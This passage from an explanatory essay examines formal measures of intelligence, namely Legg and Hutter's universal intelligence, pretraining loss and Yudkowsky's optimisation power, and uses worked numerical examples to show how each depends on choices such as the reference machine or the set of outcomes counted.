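In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't refer to people. Both are also among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, which uses the measure as its theoretical background. It adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer program could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a robot's surroundings. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

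Suppose there are only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, and agent B earns 0.6 and 1.0. A's weighted total is 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119, and B's is 0.6/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.106, so A counts as more intelligent.

The formula has no ceiling at human ability. Its highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, favours the simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score, because no program can find K for every environment, so we have no table of human scores to check the measure against. Researchers can approximate a score with a sample of environments, but the simplest environments get the most weight and may have little to do with science or business.

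A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language or, in the formal theory, on the reference machine that runs it. A language with chess built in can describe a chess environment in one short command, while a language without it needs many lines. Suppose a second machine swaps the two program lengths in the example, making them 5 and 3 bits. A's total is then 0.053 and B's is 0.144, so B counts as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

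Changing the machine can greatly alter an environment's weight because program lengths are exponents here. A difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. Theorists often set this dependence aside because changing the machine alters every program length by at most a fixed number of bits.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. For an agent that always presses the same button, we can choose a machine whose shortest program describes a world that gives a steady reward for pressing that button and nothing ever again after any other action. If this world gets nearly all the weight, the agent gets nearly the highest possible score. An AIXI designed for a different machine can do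 almost as badly as possible.

The formula gives no reason to prefer one machine over another, although nobody would choose such a contrived machine in practice and many ordinary programming languages might give similar rankings. Genewein and colleagues mention limiting the sum to tasks of current or future human interest. This would make the score more relevant, but people would again be choosing the tasks.

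Pretraining loss is a practical measure with a related theoretical basis. Genewein and colleagues describe training a large model to predict text as a limited approximation of the ideal predictor inside AIXI. Loss has no human reference point, which makes it hard to interpret. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. We have to test a model to find out what it can do at a given loss.

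### Rare outcomes

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested measuring how strongly a system steers the world towards the outcomes it prefers. We list the possible outcomes, count those that the system would consider at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. If the resulting share is q, the optimisation power is

−log₂(q) bits.

This is the formula for difficulty by rarity, except that it counts outcomes instead of people. The rarity scale ends at about 33 bits because there are only 8.2 billion people, but the number of possible outcomes has no such limit.

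Suppose a delivery van has to visit ten customers. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders. If a route planner finds an order that only three others match or beat, q is 4/3,628,800 and the planner scores 19.8 bits. The shortest route, if there is only one, scores 21.8 bits. The calculation uses only the ranking of the routes from best to worst, so measuring them in miles, minutes or litres of fuel would give the same result as long as the ranking didn't change.

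The measure depends on which outcomes we count. There are also 3,628,800 routes that miss one customer. Including them doubles the total, so the planner gains one bit without finding a better route.

For continuous outcomes, we also have to choose how to measure the space of possibilities. If a dart lands 1 cm from the centre of a board with a radius of 32 cm, 1/1,024 of the board's area is at least as close to the centre, which gives 10 bits. If we measure by distance from the centre instead of area, the share is 1/32, which gives 5 bits. For an achievement such as curing a disease, there is no agreed list of the other ways the world could have turned out.

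More bits also don't always mean a harder task. Putting 100 numbered cards in order is worth 525 bits because there are so many possible arrangements, but a child can do it. Finding a ten-digit code by trial and error is worth only 33 bits but takes about 5 billion attempts on average. Yudkowsky's fuller account treats intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, so the resources a system uses matter as well as its results. Efficiency alone would favour a simple sorting program, which can order 100 numbers in far less than a second. Requiring efficiency across many domains rules that program out, but then someone again has to choose and weight the domains.
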